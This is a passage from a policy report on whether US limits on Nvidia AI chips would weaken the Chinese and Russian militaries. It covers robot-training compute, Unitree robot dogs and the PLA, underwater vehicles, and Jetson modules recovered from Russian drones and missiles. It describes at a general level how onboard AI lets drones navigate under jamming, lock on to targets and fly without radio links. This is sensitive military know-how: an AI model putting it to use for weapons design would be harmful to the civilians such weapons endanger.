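| Nvidia's GR00T N1, 2 billion parameters | 2025 | up to 1,024 H100s | about 50,000 |

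Training GR00T N1 took about 200,000 times as many chip-hours as training the two-legged walking controller, and on a faster chip. GR00T N1 and OpenVLA are not among the newest models, and their successors may have taken more. The figures also leave out the compute used to train the image and language models that the developers started from.

But training a large language model takes far more than 50,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek used 2.788 million H800 hours to train V3, about 56 times as many. At the H800's rental price of $5.28 an hour, training GR00T N1 would cost about $264,000.

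A developer could also do the job on H20s. They do arithmetic 6.7 times slower than H100s, so it would take about 335,000 H20 hours. A cluster of 1,024 H20s would take two weeks, compared with two days for the same number of H100s. A large Chinese company could easily find a thousand H20s, though a small robotics start-up might struggle to.

Nvidia's researchers spent even more chip time generating data. To supplement 88 hours of real recordings, they used a video model to create 827 hours of artificial ones, which took about 105,000 hours on L40 graphics chips. Generating video is inference, so an inference chip can in principle contribute a lot to robot training. But the H20 isn't especially good at this kind of inference. A typical video model works on a whole clip at once, so its performance depends more on the chip's arithmetic speed than on its memory bandwidth.

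### What a chip restriction could slow

Restricting data-centre chips could hardly affect a robot's ability to walk, because a single gaming card is enough to train a walking controller. The United States bars sales of one such card, the RTX 4090, to China, but Nvidia has sold a slightly slower version there. A controller that takes 15 minutes to train on one card would still take less than a day on a card 50 times slower.

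Training general models is more exposed to chip restrictions, but it still takes only modest computing power. A shortage of recordings may hold developers back more than a shortage of chips, and China is well placed to supply recordings. Fenkell cited Scale AI's estimate that Chinese companies hold about 90% of the market for robot training data and produce it at 60% lower cost than American companies can. Scale AI sells competing data and was asking the government to treat China's lead as a security threat, so the numbers need outside confirmation. Still, a chip restriction wouldn't reduce China's supply of recordings.

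A restriction would most affect a robot's ability to run a large model on board. A developer can make up for slower training chips by using more of them or waiting longer. A robot can't do either, because it has a fixed amount of space and power and has to react in time.

It is less clear how many robots need such a model. *Physical AI*, a CSET primer for policymakers (VerWey, 2026), judges that ordinary commercial processors provide "more than enough compute for most current robots". It also points out that humanoids can finish half marathons and dance at festivals but struggle to find their own way down a street. Walking and dancing take minutes to train. If developers solve navigation and general problem-solving with much larger models, robots will need stronger modules than most carry now, and a restriction would have more effect.

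### How much Chinese robot makers depend on Nvidia

Most major Chinese robotics companies use Nvidia's products, according to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. Unitree, UBTech, Galbot, EngineAI and AgiBot were among the first companies anywhere to receive Jetson Thor. They also depend on Nvidia's software. Unitree trains its robots to perform complex movements in Isaac Lab, Nvidia's reinforcement learning software, and Galbot used Isaac Sim to produce a set of simulated hand grasps.

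Unitree is the most important of these companies for military purposes because it dominates the market for robot dogs. The research firm TrendForce puts its share of the worldwide market for four-legged robots at 69.75%. Unitree's stock listing prospectus disclosed that imports make up about 20% of what it buys. The prospectus didn't name the foreign products, but it named a Chinese supplier, Beijing Plink AI Technology, that sells Unitree modules from "certain international" brands. Kharon, an American company that investigates sanctions and supply chains, found that Nvidia's Jetson was the only such brand in Plink's related online listings. This evidence is circumstantial, but it fits with MERICS's report that Unitree was an early recipient of Thor. The 20% covers all of Unitree's imports, so Nvidia's share can't be higher than that.

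Chinese companies are much less dependent on foreign suppliers for the rest of the robot. MERICS reports that China is home to 63% of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid parts. Chinese companies still buy their best precision screws from Germany and Japan. They are weakest in the software for training, sensing and control, which foreign companies dominate.

#### Domestic substitutes

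Chinese chip makers already offer replacements for Nvidia's weaker modules. In 2025, D-Robotics, which grew out of the car-chip maker Horizon Robotics, introduced robot boards that it rates at 80 to 128 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The Jetson Orin modules that Unitree has offered as an option on its Go2 robot dog are rated at 40 to 100 trillion. Nvidia's Thor is rated at about 1,035 trillion, roughly eight times as high as the better D-Robotics board. Makers calculate these ratings differently, so they are only a rough guide. Still, they suggest that China could replace the modules in today's robot dogs sooner than those in its most advanced humanoids.

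Changing the module also means rewriting software that engineers built for Nvidia's chips. For simulation, the main alternative to Nvidia's software is MuJoCo, which is also foreign and is maintained by Google DeepMind. It is free and runs on ordinary processors, so Chinese companies can use it without Nvidia. Nvidia has also published the code for Isaac Lab, and the US government has no practical way to take back copies already downloaded in China, but Chinese developers would still need Nvidia cards to run it without major changes.

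Unitree promises in its prospectus to build a "full-stack domestic infrastructure", and it has good reason to, since it is moving into work that needs more computing. According to TrendForce, the company planned to spend more than 2 billion yuan, over half the money from its share sale, on developing AI models for robots. It also aims to have the capacity to make 115,000 four-legged robots a year within five years.

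#### Nvidia's partnership with Unitree

On 1 June 2026, Nvidia announced a humanoid robot for researchers that combines a Unitree body, based on the H2 Plus, with Nvidia's computer and software. The robot stands nearly six feet tall and has five-fingered hands made by another company, Sharpa. Unitree was due to start selling it in late 2026. Nvidia named four institutions that would use it: Stanford, the University of California San Diego and the research institute Ai2 in the United States, and ETH Zurich in Switzerland. Nvidia also promised to adapt its tools to Unitree's smaller G1, which many laboratories already own.

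Nvidia and Unitree's humanoid was for universities outside China, and nothing in the announcement connects it to the PLA. The partnership matters for security because Nvidia is making its software work well on Unitree's robots and then publishing it. A Chinese military laboratory with a G1 could download the same tools as Stanford, but it would still need a Jetson, or a good substitute, to run the larger models on the robot.

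The partnership made people uneasy in both countries. Critics in China argued that it could leak Chinese technology and data to the United States and endanger national security (TechNews, *與輝達合造人型機器人，宇樹科技在中國陷入質疑*, 2026). The Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies a week after Nvidia's announcement (Stan, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*, 2026). Nvidia nevertheless kept expanding its robotics platform and introduced another humanoid reference design in October (Rojas, *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design*, 2026).

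### Robot dogs and the PLA

The PLA has shown armed robot dogs several times. In May 2024, Chinese state television broadcast footage of an exercise with Cambodian troops in which Unitree's B1 joined soldiers and armed drones in a simulated assault on a town. A Chinese soldier told the broadcaster that the robot could replace people in reconnaissance and strikes. In April 2025, the PLA released a video titled "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come", in which a Unitree Go2 ran beside soldiers and fired a rifle from its back. Kharon, which described both videos in 2025, also found that a college in Chongqing had mounted a rifle on one Unitree dog and a rocket launcher on another for a military training exercise. Armed "robot wolves" appeared in Beijing's military parade in September 2025.

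These displays show that the PLA has such robots and wants people to know it, but they are weaker evidence about the robots' AI. A soldier can steer a robot dog and fire its gun by remote control, so the robot's own software may only have to keep it upright. The videos also don't show which processor the robots contained. Unitree has sold the Go2 with an ordinary eight-core processor and offered the Jetson as an extra on the version for researchers, so a Unitree logo doesn't mean a robot contained an Nvidia chip.

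#### The tender for a robot dog with a Jetson

The only public document that directly connects an Nvidia module to a PLA robot dog is a tender that Business Insider found. The buyer wanted a Jetson for a 33-pound (15-kilogram) robot dog in a pilot project, but the PLA later withdrew the request, according to Neowin. A Go2 weighs about that much, although other small robot dogs weigh nearly as much. A buyer who specifies a Jetson probably wants the robot to recognise objects or find its own way, because the robot could walk without one.

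The tender shows that at least one unit was interested, but the PLA withdrew it and may then have cancelled the project, changed its requirements or bought the part another way. A Jetson would have been easy to find, since Chinese suppliers such as Plink sell them openly. Nvidia told Business Insider that buying "a handful of older products" to test American competitors was not a national security concern. That is reasonable for a single pilot project, but it would not apply if the PLA decided to put the module in thousands of robots.

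McFaul and Bresnick have also reviewed procurement documents in which the PLA sought Unitree robot dogs. These documents are better evidence of demand for the robots than the videos are.

#### Unitree's position

Unitree says it doesn't sell to the Chinese military. In 2022 it joined Boston Dynamics and four other companies in pledging publicly not to weaponise their robots or help others do so. The companies also promised to review what customers planned to do with the robots, but only "when possible". Unitree did not answer Kharon's questions about military exercises, any agreements with the PLA or its sales to universities with military links. Austin Wang, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Kharon that Chinese rules introduced in March 2025 would make it illegal for the company to disclose details of how the PLA uses its robots.

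The PLA could have obtained the robots without Unitree's help, because they are sold commercially and a Go2 costs about $1,600. In 2023, US Marines armed a Unitree robot with a rocket launcher for a test, which suggests that adding a weapon doesn't require the manufacturer's cooperation.

Unitree's robots may also reach the military through universities. According to Kharon, at least eight universities that bought from Unitree have licences for classified defence research or manufacturing. Two of them, the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, are among the "Seven Sons". A third customer, North University of China, said in its 2022 purchase documents that it wanted the robot for "weapon science and technology". If Unitree read that description, the sale seems hard to reconcile with its pledge, but the university may have given the company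 a different description.

Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on advances in four-legged movement that the US Army and other military programmes had funded, according to researchers and a former official interviewed for *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026). One of the researchers, Gavin Kenneally, said the Army-funded project became "basically, the first Unitree robot that had any kind of scale". Kenneally co-founded Ghost Robotics, which sells robot dogs to the US military, so he has a commercial interest in the story. If he is right, the knowledge that made Unitree's robots successful had already reached China, and withholding chips would not recover it.

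#### Value on the battlefield

Analysts told Kharon that robot dogs probably have limited battlefield use for now. A small robot dog can carry little weight and run for a few hours at most. If a soldier controls it by radio, the enemy can jam the signal. But it can climb stairs and search rooms, so reconnaissance inside buildings is a more plausible use than replacing infantry in the open.

Better AI could remove the need for a constant radio link. YingYu Lin, a specialist on the PLA at Tamkang University in Taiwan, described the next phase as "putting the brain on the robot". A robot that could search a building and report back without an operator would be much more useful than the ones in the videos. It would need on-board software to build a map, avoid obstacles and recognise people. That is more demanding than walking, but much less demanding than understanding any instruction in any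 setting. A Jetson Orin-class module can already do much of this, and a Chinese substitute could too, judging by its rated speed.

### The call to control robots' chips

On 17 March 2026, a subcommittee of the House Committee on Homeland Security held a hearing on DeepSeek and Unitree. *US sounds alarm over China’s humanoid robots amid security concerns*, a South China Morning Post report published in The Star, listed extending export controls to AI inference chips among several measures the witnesses had recommended. Only one of the four witnesses asked for this in a written statement.

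That witness, Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations, had worked on China policy at the National Security Council under President Biden. He argued that China has the advantage in manufacturing, energy and engineers, which leaves computing as the main area where the United States is ahead. He wrote that a robot's "brain" increasingly runs on the machine itself and needs an advanced chip, while its "limbs" come from China. He therefore recommended that the government strengthen the existing controls and "consider expanding" them to inference chips used in advanced robots.

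Doshi supported the first part of this argument by citing estimates that the best American data-centre chips were four to five times as capable as China's best. He gave no comparable figures for robot modules, and the gap may be much smaller for those used in the kind of robot dog the PLA has displayed. His claim that robots need advanced chips is also in tension with VerWey's view that ordinary chips are enough for most current robots. They could both be right if Doshi was thinking of the next generation of robots.

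The other three witnesses had commercial interests in the outcome:

- Matthew Malchano is a vice-president of Boston Dynamics, which competes directly with Unitree. He told the subcommittee that its Spot robot had dominated sales to researchers from 2020 to 2022 and had since lost that market to cheaper Chinese robots, particularly Unitree's. He asked for a security review of foreign robots and a national robotics commission.
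- Fenkell's employer, Scale AI, sells robot training data. He asked Congress to have Chinese robot data investigated as a security threat.
- Michael Robbins runs AUVSI, a trade association for makers of uncrewed vehicles that counts Boston Dynamics among its members. He asked for limits on government purchases of Chinese robots and support for American manufacturers.

Each of them asked for measures that would help their own company or members. Their security concerns may still be valid, and Malchano's point that an agile civilian robot will eventually be useful in war is hard to dispute. Malchano didn't ask for a chip restriction, although one would also have hurt Boston Dynamics' main Chinese competitor. The witness who proposed the restriction had no evident commercial stake in it, so the others' interests are a poor reason to dismiss it.

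Writing the rule would be difficult. Nvidia rates Thor at 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations per second, but this includes operations on zeros that the chip skips. Without them, the rate is 1,035 trillion, which gives a TPP of about 4,140. That is 75% higher than the H20's TPP but below 4,800, the level at which the rules cover any chip. The lower thresholds don't cover Thor because they apply only to chips designed or marketed for data centres. Thor also looks more dangerous than an H20 when measured by TPP, although its memory bandwidth is about a fifteenth of the H20's and it would be far worse at serving or training a large language model.

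BIS could lower the limit for chips outside data centres, but a limit that covered Thor would also cover some gaming cards. The Jetson Orin is closer to what a robot dog carries, and even its strongest version has a TPP of only about 1,100, so a limit low enough to cover it would also cover many ordinary gaming cards. A rule aimed at robots would probably have to define products by their purpose, for example as modules sold for use in autonomous machines. Chinese companies could respond by building robots around laptop processors.

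Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the South China Morning Post after the hearing that he didn't expect major policy changes soon. But the Pentagon listed Unitree in June, and in July the Federal Communications Commission banned imports of new foreign-made humanoids, according to Scripps News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). Both measures restrict what Americans may buy from China, and neither stops Nvidia from selling Jetsons to Unitree.

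## What do underwater vehicles, drones and missiles show?

The best physical evidence of AI chips in weapons comes from Ukraine, where investigators have recovered Nvidia Jetson modules from several types of Russian drone and a cruise missile. There seems to be no comparable public evidence about China's uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs). Yet a UUV needs its onboard computer even more than a drone or a robot dog does, because it can barely communicate underwater.

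### Why an underwater vehicle needs its own computer

Seawater conducts electricity and therefore absorbs radio waves. Engineers describe how quickly a signal fades by its skin depth, the distance over which its amplitude falls to about 37% of the starting value. At all but the highest radio frequencies, the skin depth in seawater is roughly:

skin depth in metres = 250 ÷ √(frequency in hertz)

At 1 million hertz, in the AM broadcasting band, the skin depth is 25 centimetres. A vehicle 2.5 metres down is ten skin depths below the surface, where the signal has less than one 20,000th of its original amplitude. Navies can reach somewhat deeper submarines with very low frequencies, but these need huge transmitters and carry far too little data for pictures.

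Sound travels much farther under water, but only at about 1,500 metres per second, so a question to a vehicle 10 kilometres away and its answer take 13 seconds in total. Acoustic modems typically carry thousands or tens of thousands of bits per second over distances of kilometres. At 10,000 bits per second, a one-megabyte sonar picture would take 13 minutes to send, while a 100-byte message giving an object's type and position would take less than a tenth of a second. A UUV that can interpret its own sonar pictures needs to send only the short message. Even that may be too risky, because an enemy could hear it.

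The vehicle can also surface and use a radio. Chinese underwater gliders do this to send their data to one of three intelligence processing centres, according to CSET's *Leviathan Wakes*, which describes China's fleet around 2021. CSET considers this a weak point, presumably because a glider is easier to find and jam at the surface.

Power is the other constraint. Most of the Chinese vehicles in CSET's survey could not run for more than 24 hours without recharging or refuelling. *Robotic Detection of Marine Litter Using Deep Visual Detection Models* (2018) reports that a Jetson TX2, an older Nvidia module, uses 15 watts. Over 24 hours it would use 0.36 kWh, about a quarter of a 1.5 kWh battery, which is a reasonable size for a small survey vehicle. A single H20 draws up to about 400 watts, so it would use up to 9.6 kWh in the same time, not counting the server around it, and only a very large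 UUV could spare that much energy.

### What runs on board and what can stay ashore

A UUV's models mostly classify what the sonar picks up, work out where the vehicle is, and keep it from hitting things.

Active sonar sends out pulses of sound and builds a picture from the echoes. A neural network can then label parts of the picture as a rock, a pipeline or a possible mine. Passive sonar only records sound, which software usually turns into a plot of frequency against time. Engines and propellers leave distinctive lines on the plot, and a network can learn to tell types of ship apart by those lines. The technique has civilian as well as military uses. The works cited in *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024) deal with fish species, pipelines and fish farming as well as shoreline surveillance.

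Satellite navigation doesn't work under water, so an underwater vehicle estimates its position from its speed and heading. Small errors add up, and a 1% error in speed puts the vehicle a kilometre out after 100 kilometres. It can correct its estimate by matching features of the seabed against a map, or by building a map as it goes. Avoiding obstacles takes less computation, but the vehicle has to react within seconds and can't wait for instructions.

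All of this can run on small computers. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes a research UUV that carries a camera, a sonar, a Jetson Xavier and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer popular with hobbyists. Its software detects objects, builds a map and controls the vehicle, although the researchers had so far tested it only in a simulator. The marine litter researchers found the TX2 fast enough to spot rubbish in real time. In UST Media, a UUV developer named Arteaga calls the Raspberry Pi and the Jetson the "ideal trade-off" between computing and power consumption. These are civilian vehicles working at short range with cooperative or motionless targets. Submarines are much harder to detect, mainly because their signal is faint and there is a lack of examples to learn from.

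Developers can do the training ashore and copy the finished network to the vehicle, as robot makers do. A rough estimate shows how much computing that takes. A small detection network needs around 30 billion operations to process one picture, and training needs about three times as many because of the backward pass. Suppose the developer has 100,000 labelled pictures and goes through the whole set 100 times:

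3 × 30 billion × 100,000 × 100 = 9 × 10¹⁷ operations

One H20 running at 40% of its 16-bit speed would finish in about four hours. Small networks rarely use a large chip that efficiently, so a day might be more realistic. An RTX 4090 gaming card has a similar 16-bit speed and would take about as long.

As with fine-tuning, the labelled pictures are harder to get than the chip. In *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023), Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told a congressional commission that training data has to resemble the conditions in which the weapon will operate, and that data for one use seldom helps with another. Labelled satellite pictures, for example, won't train a missile's guidance computer. He added that a country at peace has far fewer chances to collect such data for weapons.

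Data-centre chips play a larger role in fixed sensor networks. A seabed sensor can send its recordings ashore by cable, so limits on bandwidth and battery life don't force it to interpret them itself. CSET describes a Chinese project from 2013, the Great Underwater Wall, to place acoustic sensors 2,000 metres down in the South China Sea to detect foreign undersea vehicles. A data centre could continuously search the recordings from such a network, using chips like the H20 for some of the work.

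### China's underwater vehicles

Three state institutions have led China's work on UUVs since the 1980s: the Shenyang Institute of Automation, the shipbuilding conglomerate CSIC and Harbin Engineering University. According to CSET, more than 40 Chinese universities had a total of 159 projects on undersea vehicles in 2019, while only 15 major universities had research teams four years earlier.

Even so, CSET judged that the fleet still consisted mainly of early experiments and prototypes. It concluded from Chinese naval writings that the PLA Navy wanted UUVs to conduct surveys and reconnaissance, lay and clear mines, inspect undersea cables and hunt submarines. The largest vehicle it found, the Haishen 6000, was 25 feet (7.6 metres) long and did not appear to carry weapons. China later displayed underwater drones at its September 2025 parade, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement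 documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. StrategyPage's *Chinese AI Controlled Robotic Submarine* (2025) reports that a Chinese company also announced a series of AI-controlled vehicles called the UUV-300 that year, but an announcement is weak evidence of what a vehicle can do.

The PLA's procurement documents show what it wants the software for. Recent tenders specify autonomous underwater vehicles and sensor networks, which Bresnick thinks may be meant for tracking US submarines. CSET had earlier found that several PLA units had awarded research contracts for deep-learning systems to recognise images and identify targets from undersea vehicles. A contract is a firmer commitment than a tender because the PLA has chosen someone to do the work, but these contracts were for research, not finished equipment.

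China's experiments with autonomous attack are older than the chips now in dispute. DroneDJ's *China develops a fully autonomous underwater attack drone* (2021) reports that Harbin Engineering University disclosed that year that one of its UUVs had found and tracked a dummy submarine without human help in a 2010 trial in or near the Taiwan Strait. The trial took place four years before Nvidia released its first Jetson. A dummy in a planned trial is a much easier target than a submarine trying to hide, but the vehicle evidently detected, located and pursued it with the processors of the time.

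None of these accounts names the processor in a Chinese UUV. The closest is *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Cheung, 2025), in which Jamestown Foundation analyst Sunny Cheung wrote that China leads in UUVs but relies on foreign suppliers for high-performance AI chips. His remark about chips concerns robotics in general, so the case that Chinese UUVs use American chips is indirect. Research vehicles elsewhere carry Jetsons, Chinese suppliers sell them openly, and one PLA unit requested one for a robot dog. At least one Chinese laboratory has probably put a Jetson in a UUV, but this doesn't show that the PLA Navy uses them in service or depends on them.

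Chips may not be the main limit. CSET named battery life as the largest barrier and thought target recognition was too unreliable for combat, though its judgement on target recognition is about five years old and image recognition has improved a lot since. In *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* (2023), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) listed China's current weaknesses in undersea warfare as quieting for nuclear submarines and propulsion for small undersea vehicles, but did not list computing. A faster module might improve a UUV's target recognition, but it would also take power from the motor.

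### Nvidia modules in Russian weapons

Ukraine's military intelligence agency takes crashed and captured Russian weapons apart and publishes the foreign parts in a database called War&Sanctions. In August 2026 it added 35 components, among them a Jetson Orin from a new air-launched cruise missile, according to Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026). These are the main finds:

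| Made public | Weapon | Module | Who examined it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Lancet-3 attack drone | Jetson TX2 | Ukrainian military |
| June 2025 | V2U attack drone | Jetson Orin | Ukrainian military intelligence |
| June 2025 | Shahed-136, MS series | Jetson Orin | Ukrainian military intelligence |
| August 2026 | S-71 Monochrome cruise missile | Jetson Orin | Ukrainian military intelligence |
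| August 2026 | Molniya attack drone | Jetson Orin | Ukrainian drone experts, officers and forensic investigators |

The Lancet is a small drone that a crew of two launches from a catapult. It flies about 40 kilometres and carries a warhead of 1 to 3 kilograms. In *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, a report for the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, Faragasso identified the drone's components from published photographs and did not inspect one himself. The Lancet's TX2 is the same model that the marine litter researchers had recommended five years earlier for finding rubbish.

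The V2U matters for China as well as Russia because its Jetson sits in hardware from Leetop, a Chinese company. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) identifies the hardware as a Leetop A203 minicomputer, while Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* identifies it as an A603 carrier board, the circuit board that connects a module to its power supply and cameras. In either case, Leetop sells ready-made equipment built around the Jetson that weapons makers can use, and Chinese weapons makers could presumably buy it more easily than Russian ones.

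Ukrainian forces shot down the Shahed in Sumy region in June 2025. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reported that it had an infrared camera as well as the Jetson. On 3 July 2026, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) described the use of Molniya drones over Zaporizhzhia. Three days later, one of them killed three people at a petrol station there. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation of the attack. Ukrainian officials showed Times reporters the wrecks of two Molniyas, and the reporters photographed a Jetson in each.

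We can't tell from the finds how common the modules are. Jackson, an American lawyer, searched the Ukrainian database in November 2026 and found nine records for Nvidia parts among 6,377 components. He points out that these are records, not weapons. One record could represent a single experimental drone or thousands of identical ones.

### What a module adds to a drone

A Jetson can help a drone find its way when an enemy jams its satellite navigation. Before launch, the crew loads pictures of the ground along the route. In flight, a camera photographs the terrain below, and the software looks for features that appear in both sets of pictures, such as road junctions and field edges. It calculates the drone's position from the offset between the matching features, and the autopilot steers back on course. Without correction, an unnoticed crosswind of 5 metres per second would carry a drone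 3 kilometres off course in ten minutes. Ukrainian experts found such terrain pictures on the Jetson from Zaporizhzhia, because the Russians had not encrypted it.

American Tomahawk cruise missiles already used this method in the 1980s, comparing camera pictures with stored ones on computers far weaker than any Jetson. The Jetson lowers the cost. According to Meduza, the modules cost a few hundred dollars, so a manufacturer can afford to destroy one with every cheap drone.

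A module can also keep a drone on target after it loses its radio link, which is most likely near the target, where jammers tend to be. At its top speed of 110 kilometres per hour, a Lancet covers the last 500 metres in about 16 seconds. If the link fails in those seconds, the operator can no longer steer, but software can finish the attack by following the target from one video frame to the next. The operator still chooses the target, and the software locks on to it. Meduza reports that this kind of tracking was the only way either side had used machine vision on a large scale until now.

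The computing requirement is modest. A detection network that uses 30 billion operations per picture needs about 0.9 trillion operations per second to process 30 pictures a second. The TX2 can do about 1.3 trillion per second at 16 bits, so it could just keep up under ideal conditions. Nvidia rates even the weaker Orin modules at tens of trillions, which leaves room for a larger network or a second camera.

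Older Shaheds flew to fixed coordinates, so they could hit a building but not a vehicle that had moved. Khrystoforov says the new module selects a target automatically by comparing the camera's images with models loaded beforehand, which would allow the drone to hit moving targets. The drone also had an improved Iranian satellite navigation system with protection against jamming, so it did not rely on the camera alone.

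Finally, a drone that can fly without an operator doesn't need a radio. Many warning systems detect drones by picking up the signals between drone and operator, and Zakharchenko reported that the AI-enabled Molniyas might evade these systems. The drone that killed the three civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted anything.

### How much do the drones decide for themselves?

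To show that a weapon chose its own target, as Jackson notes, investigators need its software and some knowledge of its crew's orders. Finding a computer inside a missile is not enough. The recovered weapons differ a great deal in how much of this evidence they provide.

The only evidence that the S-71 missile uses AI is its Jetson module, which the Defence Intelligence of Ukraine wrote "may indicate" the use of AI. The module could be recognising targets, but it could equally be matching terrain, as the Tomahawk did. Missiles can also find targets without image recognition. In the same announcement, the agency listed a new seeker on Shahed-type drones that homes in on radar transmissions.

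The evidence doesn't fully support claims that the Shahed attacks autonomously. Major General Vladyslav Klochkov of Ukraine called it a "digital predator" that selects the most valuable target and strikes "without external commands", according to Tom's Hardware. But the drone that the intelligence agency dismantled had a radio modem and equipment for sending video and receiving group commands, so an operator could have taken part in the attack. Klochkov also cited the drone to argue that Ukraine should buy new weapons faster, which gave him a reason to make it sound formidable. Similarly, Faragasso wrote that the Lancet could seek and track objects autonomously, but the same report describes a ground operator who controls it.

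The evidence of autonomy is strongest for the Molniya. The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals, so nobody could have steered them after launch. The same would be true of a drone that flies to a fixed point by matching terrain, so the code is more important evidence. Ukrainian experts examined it and said it showed which kinds of target developers had trained the system to recognise. They believe that an operator sends the drone towards a place, such as a petrol station, and that the software then picks the object to hit, such as a propane tank. The press description, "fully autonomous", is a slight overstatement because a human still selects the place.

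Most of this information comes from Ukrainian officials, who want tighter sanctions on Russia. Nvidia did confirm to The New York Times that the photographed modules were Jetson Orins. The wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article, and the conclusions about that drone depend partly on similar drones that failed to explode. Jackson reports that the fact-checking site Snopes reviewed the story in November and found no credible evidence that it was false, but withheld a verdict because it had no confirmation from the Russian side.

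The attack also suggests that the system works poorly. The drone did not reach the propane tanks. According to The Insider, an independent Russian outlet, it failed to get round a building near the petrol station and exploded there. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. One attack can't establish a success rate, and a drone under an operator's control might also have hit the building. Still, the failure shows why a weapon's performance can't be judged from a recovered module. Ukraine is also running tests in Crimea of systems that select targets independently, so better evidence may come from either side.

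### Nvidia's response

Nvidia does not dispute that the modules are its products. In 2025 a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that Jetson Orins were "consumer-grade products sold to students, developers, and startups" and were neither available in Russia nor designed for military purposes. The company said it would cut off any distributor it found breaking US export rules.

The statement is probably accurate. Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022, and the modules have reached Russian factories through resale, which is hard for a manufacturer to stop. But the Jetson is useful in weapons even though Nvidia did not design it for them, because spotting a tank in a video frame is the same computing task as spotting a pallet in a warehouse.

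The finds also show the limits of John Rizzo's argument that the military can't use restricted products without Nvidia's support. He was talking about data-centre chips in China, and a large cluster does need upkeep, whereas a Jetson in an attack drone only has to work once. Russian manufacturers have used Jetsons for more than three years without official supply, and were adopting the newer Orin long after Nvidia had left the Russian market.

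### Edge modules and data-centre chips

The Ukrainian finds show that Russian manufacturers consider cheap edge modules useful enough to keep installing them, but the finds are not evidence about chips like the H20 and H200, which a small drone could neither carry nor power. Shilov (2026) writes in *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* that export controls cover AI accelerators but not hardware that can run models locally. Nvidia is barred from selling Jetsons to Russia, but it can sell them to China without the licences that an H200 needs.

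The evidence on data-centre chips comes mainly from tenders, contracts and patents, and it concerns servers. Probasco and colleagues conclude from it that looser controls would speed up the PLA's use of AI in command, surveillance and targeting. The evidence supports concern about command posts and intelligence analysis, but it is much less informative about the computers inside missiles.

Data-centre chips could still affect uncrewed vehicles through training. The PLA Rocket Force university trained its target detector on A100s, but a small detector takes perhaps a day to train on one gaming card, so the university could have managed without A100s. Russian developers may have had data-centre chips from before 2022 or from smugglers, so the finds don't prove that they trained without them. But nothing about a network that recognises propane tanks suggests that they needed many. Unlike China,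 Russia is also fighting a war that supplies fresh pictures of enemy equipment every day.

Investigators have had few chances to take Chinese weapons apart, so most public evidence about Chinese drones comes from their makers. Allen cites the manufacturer Ziyan, which stated on its website that its 38-kilogram Blowfish A2 "autonomously performs more complex combat missions". He also heard Zeng Yi, an executive at the arms maker Norinco, predict in 2018 that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. An advertisement and a forecast are poor evidence of performance, and neither identifies a chip. Cheung, who takes the threat seriously, wrote in 2025 that full autonomy in combat drones remained a challenge. In 2023, the USCC judged that China was already a world leader in missiles and that tighter US export controls were unlikely to affect its future innovation there, although it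 was assessing missile technology as a whole, not AI guidance in particular.

Larger onboard models would strengthen the link between the two kinds of chip. A drone that could follow a spoken order, or a UUV that could plan a week's patrol and revise it alone, might need a model that takes tens of thousands of chip-hours to train, as general robot models do. The recovered weapons could show whether Russia has begun to move toward larger models. The number of parameters in the network on the Molniya's unencrypted module would give a good idea of the computing used to train it, but the public accounts describe only the targets the network could recognise.

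## Would withholding the chips weaken a rival's military?

Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in 2022, yet Russian factories still fit its modules into drones. Refusing to sell a chip therefore doesn't guarantee that a military goes without it. The argument for withholding AI chips from China needs four premises:

1. The chips add military capability that the PLA can use.
2. China can't get equal capacity elsewhere.
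3. Capacity in civilian hands reaches the armed forces.
4. The gain from denying the chips exceeds the cost.

The first premise is true of chips in servers. The second is true of China as a whole, but the PLA needs so few chips that Chinese factories or resellers could probably supply them. Withholding chips would therefore weaken the PLA mainly by slowing the civilian companies whose models it adopts, and the size of that effect is hard to estimate.

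### Do the chips add military capability?

In July 2025, soon after the US government agreed to license Nvidia's H20 chip again, twenty former national security officials and experts wrote to the Commerce Department to object. They called the chip "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities", according to The Decoder's *Former officials say Nvidia's H20 chip will aid China's military AI*. They expected the chip to help China build autonomous weapons, run surveillance systems and make faster decisions in battle.

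PLA units have issued tenders for servers for surveillance and decision-making, which supports the points about those two uses. The point about autonomous weapons is weaker, because small drones run on edge modules, not H20s.

PLA units asked for at least 24 H20s to run DeepSeek's R1, and presumably expected to benefit from doing so. Nvidia's reply that the H20 would "not enhance anyone's military capabilities" is therefore too strong.

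In August 2025, Jimmy Goodrich, a senior technology adviser to RAND, gave two specific examples, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Export control expert Jimmy Goodrich* (2025). In the first, a network of drones collects battlefield communications, transcribes them and sends commanders an analysis in real time. In the second, AI agents running in dozens of data centres search for weaknesses in foreign computer systems and attack them. Goodrich argued that such capabilities depend on how much inference a country can run, not how much training it can do.

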